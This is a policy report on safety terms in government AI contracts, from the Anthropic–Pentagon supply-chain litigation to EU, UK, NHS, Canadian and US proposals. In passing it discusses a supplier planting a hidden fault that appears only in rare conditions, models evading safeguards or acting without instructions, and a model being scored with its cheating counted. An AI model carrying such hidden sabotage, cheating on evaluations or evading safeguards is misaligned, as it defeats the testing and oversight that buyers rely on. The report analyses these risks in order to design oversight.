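In the California case, Anthropic gave undisputed evidence about how the Pentagon receives Claude. A deployed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down. To change it, the company has to train a new model. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before use with prompts that imitate real work, and compare the answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. After seeing this evidence, the government dropped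 its claim that the company might switch Claude off during an operation and argued instead that it might deliver a "poisoned" update. Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why testing each model before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the worry about updates. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design". The majority did not require the department to examine each possible use of Claude before excluding the company. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology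 "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The Pentagon is right that testing cannot rule out sabotage. Evaluators would quickly notice if a new version refused to discuss weapons, but they could easily miss a fault that a developer had designed to appear only in rare circumstances. This is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. The argument about updates therefore gives the government little reason to treat Anthropic differently from its competitors. Its remaining reason was distrust of the company itself, which seemed inconsistent with its discussions in the spring about cooperating on Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

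For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

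### What other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI signed its amendment for classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The clauses it published let the Pentagon use its system for all lawful purposes. They prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans and forbid the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. They also cite the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous testing. OpenAI's limit on weapons therefore largely restates existing law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that applied even to lawful uses.

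OpenAI kept a larger technical role in return. The company says that it runs its safeguards itself in the cloud, including the software that checks for prohibited uses, and that security-cleared staff are involved in the work. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that the district court describes. His company had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his judgment needs independent support, but the government has redacted the amendment's section on oversight.

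A supplier that runs the safeguards can spot misuse that the Pentagon overlooks, and can repair a weak filter for every user at once. But it can also change that filter the day after the government's evaluators finish. A contract that leaves safeguards with the supplier should therefore require advance notice of changes and a repeat of the affected tests. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly over its ability to alter guardrails, yet OpenAI describes an arrangement that gives it more continuing control over safeguards than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

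The Pentagon has disclosed almost no terms of its May 2026 agreements with eight companies, so outsiders cannot tell what role the suppliers have in safeguards, monitoring or testing. Their roles probably differ. If the Pentagon runs one of Nvidia's published models on its own classified computers, Nvidia cannot see how the model behaves, so the department has to monitor it itself.

### Who should decide how the government uses AI

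The two sides agree on more than their public quarrel suggested. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, concedes that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business." Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier. The two sides disagree about whether a company that sells to the government may keep some lawful uses off limits.

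The Pentagon's first argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can enforce it, but the public has no comparable control over the head of a software company. If suppliers set the limits, the rules for military force could also vary with the model an officer uses.

One practical argument against letting suppliers prohibit uses is that a commander under attack cannot wait to call the supplier for an exception. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) mainly objects that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

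These are good reasons for the government to make the final decisions on policy, but they do not show that lawful uses are safe. The law may permit an officer to act on a model's target list, but neither legal permission nor an election result shows how often the list is wrong.

Suppliers answer that they know their products' limits. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A developer that has seen a model fail in its own tests has evidence that an officer relying on sales material lacks. Companies may also decline to sell for a use they consider unsafe.

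A supplier's knowledge also has limits. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and took no part in running its evaluations, so the department may know more about how Claude performs on military tasks. Anthropic also objected on grounds other than reliability, arguing that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that dropping the limits would contradict its values. This is a political argument on which an AI developer has no special authority, though many people will find it persuasive.

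A test can settle at least part of the claim about autonomous weapons. The parties could agree that the Pentagon may use a model for any lawful purpose, but may let a version of it direct weapons only after that version has passed a named test in realistic conditions. The supplier would contribute its knowledge to the design of the test, and the government would decide on the use once the model passed. This would not have resolved the dispute over surveillance, because part of Anthropic's objection would remain even if Claude worked perfectly.

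Suppliers now have a reason not to propose such a condition. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can exclude a company whose restrictions might deny it a function, even if the company's motives are good. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A test condition is easier to defend than a permanent ban because it lapses when the model passes. But until then it still restricts a lawful use, and a supplier cannot be sure that the Pentagon would treat it differently from a ban.

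## Safety terms in other governments' AI contracts

An any-lawful-use term doesn't give evaluators a defined task to test for. Several other governments first state what the AI system is for, then tie the supplier's or the agency's safety duties to that purpose. Most of their texts call for an assessment before use, but the supplier often carries it out, and the texts usually leave the consequences of a failure to the rest of the contract.

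### The EU model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a schedule that a public body can attach to its contract with an AI supplier. High-risk is the EU AI Act's label for AI used in certain sensitive areas, such as deciding who receives public benefits, or as a safety component of a regulated product. The clauses are optional, and the Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position.

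The buyer describes the system's intended purpose in an annex. Before delivery, the supplier must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test the system. Testing "shall be carried out against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the supplier must choose its measures and pass marks before it sees the results and cannot pick the most favourable measure afterwards. A probabilistic threshold allows some errors, for example one summary in 100 that omits a material fact. If the buyer asks, the supplier must also test the system in the buyer's environment.

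But the supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The clauses define delivery as the moment the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions and is ready for use. They set no minimum number of days for the buyer's own tests after delivery. They also leave acceptance and payment to the main contract, so a buyer that wants to make either depend on test results has to write that condition there.

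The Commission leaves the annex on accuracy levels blank, so the buyer has to set the minimum level. If the buyer doesn't, the clauses require only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

Before delivery, the supplier must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. The supplier verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. Because the company is mostly reviewing its own paperwork, the assessment could reveal a skipped test but is less likely to reveal a badly designed one.

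The supplier must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. A supplier of a hosted language model might try to avoid repeating it by listing future upgrades as foreseen changes. However, the documentation must include test reports for such changes, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The buyer therefore has a good argument for treating each successor model as a substantial modification if it affects compliance.

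Once the system is in use, the buyer can audit the supplier once per calendar year or in relation to a substantial modification. The supplier must explain its risk management, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer pays for any outside auditor and normally pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, but not if the audit finds a breach.

Suppose the benefits agency's annex allowed one omission in 100 letters, an audit found omissions in 3 per cent of letters, and the agency gave the supplier 30 days to fix the tool. A supplier that misses the deadline is "in default by operation of law", which generally means that the agency can use the remedies in the main contract without sending another warning. Until then, nothing in the clauses suspends the fee or stops caseworkers from using the tool. At 300 letters per working day, they would handle about 6,300 letters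 in those 30 days, and about 190 of those would have a faulty summary.

The lighter version is for AI that is not high-risk. Its Dutch text, the European Commission's *Modelcontractbepalingen voor overheidsopdrachten op het gebied van AI zonder hoog risico* (2025), keeps the tests before delivery and the duty to correct faults immediately. It drops the quality management system, the conformity assessment, and the audit with its automatic default. The buyer can still demand information proving compliance but has no right under the clauses to visit the supplier or interview its staff.

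The lighter version is stricter by default in two respects. It requires the supplier to help the buyer assess effects on fundamental rights and explain individual decisions to the people affected, while the high-risk version marks both duties as optional.

Suppliers still have good reason to prefer the lighter version of the clauses. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells commented on earlier drafts before the AI Act was final, and expected most purchases to fall under that version. He also warned that if suppliers could assess for themselves whether a use was high-risk, they might skew the assessment to get the lighter version. A buyer can avoid this by attaching the high-risk clauses whenever a mistake would be serious. The Commission allows their use even for algorithms that do not count as AI under the Act.

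### How the clauses connect to the AI Act

The contract requires a conformity assessment similar to one in the AI Act, but completing it does not necessarily satisfy the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes two routes under the Act, internal assessment and third-party assessment. The contract requires only an internal check, so a supplier whose product needs a third-party assessment must arrange that as well.

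The contract can take effect before the Act's high-risk rules do. In May 2026, EU lawmakers postponed those rules, partly because technical standards were late. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). If the benefits agency signs the high-risk clauses in January 2027 for delivery in March, the supplier must assess the system about nine months before the rules apply.

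Suppliers will eventually be able to follow official technical standards, called harmonised standards, and be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management systems. A buyer could cite that standard in its contract now but would still have to devise its own accuracy and safety tests.

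The Act also requires public authorities themselves to assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, as a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. An agency will often need the supplier's help with this, so it should keep the optional cooperation clause in the high-risk version. Otherwise, like the US agency in the earlier example, it could have a duty to assess a system but no right to the necessary information.

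The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry could still attach the clauses, because they bind the supplier by contract whether or not the Act applies.

### The British military's directive

The UK has a separate text for military AI. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), tells the ministry's staff how to develop, buy and use AI. Teams must assess a project's ethical risks, which include physical harm, at the start and again when material changes affect the risk. The rating then determines who has to approve the project:

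- for a critical risk, the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, ministers;
- for a severe or major risk, a body that oversees the whole department, such as its investment committee;
- for a moderate or minor risk, the military service or other organisation running the project.

The ministry bases the rating on the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. Suppose a tool recommends which army vehicles are safe to drive, and mechanics are supposed to check each recommendation. Assuming they do, the risk may be minor, and the army can approve the tool itself. But if busy mechanics stop checking, the tool will have received less scrutiny than it needed.

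The directive has stricter requirements for testing. Developers must keep data for independent verification separate from training data. Testing must cover the full range of conditions the system is designed for, including unusual cases, and must show that the system behaves safely outside that range. After an update, testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones, which is a sensible rule for successor models.

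The directive states that "MOD teams contracting suppliers of AI must require them to demonstrate competence". If a model will be used in a safety-related task, its supplier must show that it has suitable people, processes and experience, and provide evidence for its safety argument. A supplier that builds on another company's software must also explain why this does not undermine confidence in the result. That rule would cover an integrator using someone else's language model.

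Like OMB's memoranda, the directive binds a supplier only through the contract. Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, confirmed in a parliamentary answer that AI bought from outside the ministry must meet the same standards as AI developed within it (Pollard (2025), in *Defence*). The directive requires staff to monitor AI in use and to keep assuring it after modifications, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a policy brief by Di Cooke, finds that these requirements have not yet become concrete contract terms.

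The directive requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until the appropriate level of management has reviewed it. That protects the people exposed to the system, although the supplier may still be paid in the meantime. The ministry's cover note weakens the text somewhat by describing it as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

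They may have less time to do so. Since April 2026, the ministry has bought software and AI through a three-month fast-track process. It previously took an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million. The ministry is also piloting the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions and under attack. These tests could produce useful evidence before a contract is awarded, but CSIS notes that the arena is not permanent and that there is no set process for using its results in monitoring after deployment.

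### Clinical safety in the English health service

In England's health service, developers of health software, including AI tools, and the organisations that adopt it must both assess its clinical risks. Standard DCB0129 applies to the developers and DCB0160 to the adopting organisations. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes these assessments as legally required. The developer must also appoint a clinical safety officer and maintain safety documents.

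The division makes sense because neither side knows enough to judge the risk alone. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts discharge letters. A draft may omit a drug allergy, and the supplier relies on a doctor to notice, so it records this danger in its hazard log, a running list of dangers and safeguards. The supplier can measure how often the model omits allergies, but only the hospital can find out whether doctors on a crowded ward read the drafts closely.

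NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes an assurance process in which the supplier submits a risk management plan, the hazard log and a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Defence Standard 00-056 requires. NHS England's clinical safety group issues a "Clinical Authority to Release" only after it has reviewed and signed off this evidence and other checks are complete. This comes close to a test condition, because someone other than the supplier can block the release. But reviewing documents is weaker than independently testing the model, particularly if the supplier chose the tests.

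Researchers concluded from a survey that health service organisations are "systematically failing to comply" with the digital safety standards, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. The researchers acknowledge that their data lacked depth and context, and the survey left out primary care and adult social care. The survey is still strong evidence that a legal duty to assess software is not enough if nobody checks whether hospitals have done it.

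NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the current versions of the standards to 2018, before hospitals could buy chatbots based on large language models. The health service is reviewing both standards, partly to reflect advances in AI, and a public consultation closed on September 11, 2026. One useful change would be to specify when a successor model requires a new safety case.

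### Canada and Australia

Under the Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before automating all or part of an administrative decision. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, the decision and the people affected. The answers give a raw impact score as a percentage of the maximum. Each quarter of the scale corresponds to a level from I to IV, which determines the department's duties.

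A second set of questions covers safeguards. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for these, it can reduce its impact score by 15 per cent:

**final score = raw score × 0.85**

Suppose a benefits system has a raw score of 56 per cent, which puts it at level III. Enough safeguards can lower its final score to 47.6 per cent, which puts it at level II. Under the directive as it stood in 2025, a person had to make the final decision at level III, but a level II system could decide without direct human involvement. The reduction rewards departments for adding safeguards, but it also lets a department remove the human check through its answers on a form, before anyone has measured how well the safeguards work.

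The directive partly compensates for this by requiring tests for unintended bias before launch and, from level II upwards, review by experts. The department must also publish the assessment. For proprietary systems, it must keep the right to access them for testing if there is an audit, investigation or court case. The supplier's contract needs to include this right, which is narrower than a right to test every new version.

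Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers optional model clauses for agencies' contracts. The clauses distinguish between a supplier that uses AI while providing a service, such as a consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot, and a supplier that sells the agency an AI system. In the first case, the main concern is whether the agency knows about the AI and has agreed to its use. In the second, the agency also needs terms on how the system works, who oversees it and how it is tested. GSA's March draft could have applied the same duties to both kinds of supplier.

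### US states and cities

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's state agencies in September 2023 to prepare for generative AI, and the state issued purchasing guidelines the following year. Under these guidelines, bidders disclose any generative AI in what they offer, and the buying agency's chief information officer assesses the risk before the agency signs the contract. Riskier purchases also involve the state's technology department. An agency can therefore reject a product while it can still choose another bidder, but the guidelines do not set a general pass mark for safety.

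Cities have less bargaining power, so some work together. The GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023, publishes a standard vendor agreement and an AI fact sheet on which the supplier describes the system's purpose, training data, test results and known limitations. If many cities ask the same questions, a supplier can answer once, and a small city does not need its own expert to write the questions. The answers are still the supplier's own account, so a city that wants to rely on them should attach the completed sheet to the contract so that a false answer is a breach.

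Standard terms help only when a purchase goes through the staff who use them. Johnson, Silva, Leon and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They found that AI tools can enter a city without conventional competitive purchasing, for example because they cost too little to require it. Purchasing rules often depend on a tool's price rather than the risks of what it does. Employees also had trouble getting suppliers to share information. Nineteen interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, but they show why a city with a good standard agreement may still use AI that nobody has assessed.

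### How the texts compare

| Text | When the assessment takes place | Who performs it | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk clauses | Before delivery, with later audits | Supplier; buyer or its auditor | Correction, then default if the supplier misses the audit deadline |
| EU light clauses | Before delivery | Supplier | Correction; other remedies depend on the main contract |
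| UK JSP 936 | From the start of a project and throughout use | Ministry and supplier | System leaves use until reviewed |
| English clinical standards | Before use in patient care | Supplier and health organisation | NHS England can withhold release in one process |
| Australian model clauses | As the contract provides | As the contract provides | Remedies in the contract |
| Canadian directive | Before launch | Department, with expert review from level II | Department must fix the problem before launch; supplier's liability depends on the contract |
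| California guidelines | Before the contract is signed | Buying agency | Agency can decline to buy |
| GovAI fact sheet | Usually before the contract is signed | Supplier | City can decline to buy, or enforce the answers if they are in the contract |

Little is known about how often governments use these terms. There appears to be no public count of contracts containing the EU clauses. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an opinion article, describes them as an increasingly reliable source of good practice for private companies, but gives no figures on how many have adopted them. The GovAI Coalition has hundreds of member agencies, but an agency can join without using the agreement.

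UK Defence Journal reports that each major British defence organisation has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. The appointments show that the Ministry of Defence has begun to carry out JSP 936, but not how many contracts contain its requirements. Canada is the easiest country to check because departments must publish their assessments. A researcher could compare these assessments with a list of automated systems in use, after removing any systems the directive does not cover.

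## Proposals to make safety assessment a contract condition

Most of the terms described so far give a government information about an AI system's safety, or a way to obtain it, but don't specify what happens after a bad result. US lawmakers and researchers have proposed firmer conditions. Their proposals differ mainly in what the government may not do until the condition is met: consider a supplier's bid, choose it, pay for the product, accept it, use it or renew the contract.

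The choice of stage involves a trade-off. The government has the most bargaining power early in a purchase, but at that point it knows little about how the product will perform in its own offices. Later it knows more but has less bargaining power.

| Stage | What a supplier can lose | What evaluators can examine by then |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility to bid | The chance to compete | Documents, or the standard product |
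| Scoring of bids | The award | The standard product |
| Payable milestone | One instalment | A prototype or early version |
| Acceptance | The unpaid part of the price | The version staff will use |
| Permission to use | Nothing, unless payment depends on use | The installed system and its users |
| Renewal | Future income | The system's record in real work |

### Conditions before the award

The *PREPARED for AI Act*, which Senators Gary Peters and Thomas Tillis introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2024, would have barred agencies from buying AI for a high-risk use unless the contract included certain terms. The supplier would have had to disclose the system's intended purpose and potential risks, and provide documents on request. The contract would also have had to require continuing tests suited to the use, and let the agency consider suspending a system whose risks outweighed its benefits.

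The bill also required suppliers to tell the agency about any "adverse outcome" and its cause, and it defined the term to include the wrongful denial of a benefit. A supplier would have had to tell the benefits agency, for example, if it learned that its letter summaries had led caseworkers to refuse valid claims.

The bill would have required contracts to include a testing term, but a contract that provided for quarterly tests and set no pass mark would have complied. A separate section required an evaluation before deployment, with exceptions and waivers, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024). The committee approved the bill by eight votes to three, but Congress never enacted it. AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies lists it as defunct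 (*PREPARED for AI Act*, 2024). OMB's memoranda now address some of the same issues, but the White House can withdraw them without congressional approval.

For US states, the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) proposes a simpler entry condition. A supplier would have to complete a fact sheet about its AI before winning a contract, and again before renewal. The paper also calls for standard clauses and a review that becomes stricter as the risk rises. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, who wrote it, analysed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 per cent of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability. These figures suggest that states seldom ask suppliers for much in these areas, although one well-drafted test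 provision can matter more than its share of the text.

A fact sheet costs little and lets an agency compare suppliers. But a supplier can complete the fact sheet by reporting poor test results, so the agency needs some way to count those results against the supplier.

Agencies can assess safety before signing a contract by scoring it as part of each bid. IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2025, sets out a process for buying AI in which agencies critically evaluate suppliers and their products before signing. With scoring, however, a supplier can make up for a dangerous product with good marks elsewhere. If safety counts for 20 of 100 points, a supplier with 4 points for safety and 76 for everything else beats one with 18 and 60. The agency can prevent this by also setting a minimum safety score.

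### Conditions after the award

Courtney proposes that Pentagon contracts require contractors to deliver model cards, which describe a model's design, performance and known faults. Courtney also wants attack testing to become a "mandatory gate" in every Pentagon AI programme, with the results recorded on the card. Neither the Pentagon's testing manual nor the 2026 defence authorization act makes such testing a formal phase. A model could therefore do well in ordinary trials and still fail when an enemy feeds it misleading data.

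If the contract made the completed card a payment milestone, the supplier could not collect that instalment without attack test results. Courtney does not propose a payment rule or define a pass, so a programme office would have to add both. The PREPARED Act would have created a voluntary trial programme, limited to $25 million, for buying commercial technology in three phases, and an agency could have put a safety test between two of those phases.

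The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, urges the Pentagon to negotiate enough data rights to audit commercial AI systems and to have its operational test office cover more AI programmes (Toh and Ayoub, 2026, *The Business of Military AI*). These measures are meant to give the government what it needs to test systems for acceptance. Neither goes as far as first-article approval, under which the supplier has not delivered until the buyer approves a tested unit.

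More proposals deal with permission to use a system. Courtney proposes three levels of certification, from a 72-hour automated check to a full assurance case. A joint board would run them, and its authority would return to the military services if it missed its own deadlines in its first 18 months. Toh and Ayoub would tighten the rules for waiving the safeguards for national security AI. An agency could waive a safeguard only for a specific and serious national security reason, for at most a year, and with a concrete plan for bringing the system into compliance. A supplier may replace a model several times in a year, so a waiver should also lapse when the model changes.

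Congress is considering limits on use as well. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The person with that authority may still rely on an untested model. Lawmakers are more willing to require testing for hardware. The later House text of the bill would bar trainee pilots from flying the T-7 training jet until testing and corrective actions have taken place.

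*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would place duties, throughout the contract, on companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose their security practices, who can access the model's weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as theft of the weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour.

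The bill would give officials valuable evidence for a renewal decision. But its duties, like GSA's change notices, would encourage companies to test less. The bill's coverage also depends on how it measures the $100 million threshold. The July 2025 agreements would qualify based on their $200 million ceilings, but not based on the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon committed to each at award.

### An illustrative clause

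None of these proposals includes a complete contract term. The following clause combines their main ideas with an evaluation window. GSA's clause has a window for successor models, but the window here also covers the first model.

1. The evaluation window lasts 30 calendar days. It opens when the evaluators have full access, meaning the version that staff will use, its documentation, and permission to attack its safeguards.
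2. For each day that access is late, the delivery date moves back one day.
3. The supplier earns 20 per cent of the price when the evaluators complete their report. It earns the rest on acceptance, which requires a pass or a waiver.
4. Only the agency's deputy head can waive a test, in writing, with reasons and an end date.
5. A material update reopens the window. Any change to the model's weights, safety filters, hidden instructions or tools is material.

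Suppose the benefits agency signs a $1 million, 120-day contract for its letter-summarising tool. The plan allows 66 days to build, install and secure the tool, 30 to evaluate it, ten for a repair and retest, and 14 to train staff. The supplier gives the evaluators access ten days late. In their test, the tool invents facts in 12 of 1,000 summaries, more than the five the contract allows. The supplier needs seven days to fix the fault, and the evaluators need three to repeat the test.

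| Event | Planned day | Actual day |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators get full access | 66 | 76 |
| Evaluators complete their report | 96 | 106 |
| Tool passes the retest | 106 | 116 |
| Staff finish training and the agency accepts the tool | 120 | 130 |

The tool arrives ten days late only because access was late. The failed test adds no further delay because the plan allowed for one failure. If the tool had passed on the first attempt, the agency could still have accepted it on day 120.

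With a fixed delivery date, the evaluators would have had only 20 days, about 14 of them working days. The trial with caseworkers takes ten working days, which would have left about four for attack tests and everything else unless the team could do several things at once.

The supplier receives $200,000 on day 106 even though the report records a failure. If the first instalment depended on a good result, the supplier would have a reason to press the evaluators for one. The remaining $800,000 gives it a strong incentive to fix the fault. The contract should also entitle the supplier to the first instalment if the government's evaluators are late through no fault of the supplier, but it should not let the agency use the tool in the meantime.

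The second rule protects the evaluation, but if the supplier caused the delay, the agency should keep its right to compensation for the ten days. If the agency caused it, for example by failing to set up accounts on its network, the supplier may deserve a higher price. The supplier gets no extension for a slow repair. If the repair and retest had taken 31 days, the tool would have arrived on day 151, 21 days after the extended date.

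The fifth rule needs an exception for repairs, because a repair is itself a material update. Read literally, the rule would open a new 30-day window on day 113 and push delivery to day 157. After a repair, the clause should let the evaluators repeat only the failed test and a sample of the others. The full window should still apply to an update the supplier makes for its own reasons. If the supplier replaced the model on day 90, the evaluators would report on day 120 and the tool would arrive on day 144, assuming the same allowance for repair and training. The supplier's own update would make it 14 days late, which gives it a good reason not to change the model during the evaluation.

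The waiver is the easiest part of the clause to misuse, because on day 120 the deputy head may be under pressure from a minister or a launch event. A defensible waiver might let 20 caseworkers use the tool for a month on letters that they also read in full. A waiver that covered every caseworker and gave only "operational need" as the reason would defeat the purpose of the clause, though it would still leave a signed record.

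### Delay and lost military advantage

A ten-day delay may matter a great deal to a unit under attack, even if it matters little to a benefits agency. Supporters of test conditions have some evidence from the Pentagon's own study of troubled programmes, which found that difficulties in carrying out tests seldom contributed to delays, although it dealt with conventional weapons and slower schedules.

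There is also evidence on whether an untested system gives any advantage. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that target-recognition tools from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone and satellite images, correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent in snow. Soldiers were correct 84 per cent of the time. In a 2021 Air Force test, another system detected missile threats only 25 per cent of the time, because its footage came from a different angle than its training data. Today's models may do much better, but a commander who had relied on either of these systems without testing it would have got faster but less accurate results.

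The claim that assessments can be fast enough rests on argument. Nobody has shown that Courtney's 72-hour and 15-day reviews would work at scale, and Courtney acknowledges that the paper contains no cost estimates.

### Suppliers, competition and bargaining power

Industry groups warn that strict terms will drive companies away. The Coalition for Government Procurement objected that GSA's March draft let officials test models against undisclosed benchmarks and then charge suppliers for the cost of leaving. It asked for published standards, notice of any problem and a chance to fix it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) similarly argues that a different condition, proposed limits on share buybacks, could force companies out of defence work.

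Both predictions come from organisations whose members would bear the cost, and neither includes a count of companies that have left. The evidence on the other side is also indirect. In May 2026, eight companies agreed to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified systems after the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic in a dispute over terms. Large suppliers will evidently accept a demanding customer, but those agreements may contain no test condition. The better reply is to remove the reasons for the complaint. Under the illustrative clause, the supplier knows the pass mark in advance and has time to make repairs.

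Small companies have a stronger complaint, because much of the cost of an evaluation is fixed. The median contract was worth about $1 million in a set of more than 600 state AI contracts that Kim and Kesari examined. If staff time and documents for one evaluation cost a supplier $50,000, that is 5 per cent of a $1 million contract but only 0.05 per cent of a $100 million one. The Senate committee added small-business protections to the PREPARED Act in response to this problem. The government could also pay the evaluators itself, share results between agencies and ask for less when the risk is low. These ideas are sensible, but there is little evidence on how much they would help. Exempting cheap contracts is a worse solution, because a cheap tool can still make harmful mistakes.

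Bargaining power varies with the buyer. According to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026), the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and its terms can become de facto rules for the industry. But Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, told Axios that the government also needs the AI companies. A city has far less power, and a developer with millions of other customers may refuse its terms.

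Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that each purchasing route divides rights and leverage differently between the government and the contractor. States can increase their leverage by buying together, but Kim and Kesari warn that a joint contract can lock many governments into the same poor terms.

Even a small agency can bar its staff from using a system until it passes a test, and it needs no one's consent to do so. This protects the people the system would affect, but the supplier loses no money if the agency has already paid. The agency should therefore buy a short trial first and commit to a longer contract only after the test.

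### Pass marks, evaluators and empty tests

There is no agreed pass mark for the safety of a general-purpose model, and even the measurements are unsettled. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varied widely depending on how METR counted cheating. But a buyer needs only a threshold for its own use. A benefits agency can decide how many invented facts it will tolerate in its letters, and the EU's model contractual clauses already provide for thresholds of this kind.

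Even a clear pass mark can mislead if the supplier has unlimited attempts. Suppose the tool's true error rate is eight in 1,000 and the contract allows five. By luck, the tool will pass about 19 per cent of tests on 1,000 fresh letters. If the supplier takes the test three times without improving the tool, the chance of at least one pass is

**1 − (1 − 0.19)³ ≈ 0.47**

so the faulty tool gets through almost half the time. With 4,000 letters and a limit of 20 errors, the same tool would pass a single test less than 2 per cent of the time. The contract should either limit the number of retests or require a larger sample for each one.

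The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. Suppose an agency's team can run two 30-day evaluations at a time, or about 24 a year. If the agency buys 50 systems and each has four material updates in the first year, the full clause would require 250 evaluations. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the January 2026 memorandum, argues that Pentagon officials have gained power to waive rules while retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced the acquisition workforce. The government's AI testing centre has a small budget, which limits how much it can help other agencies.

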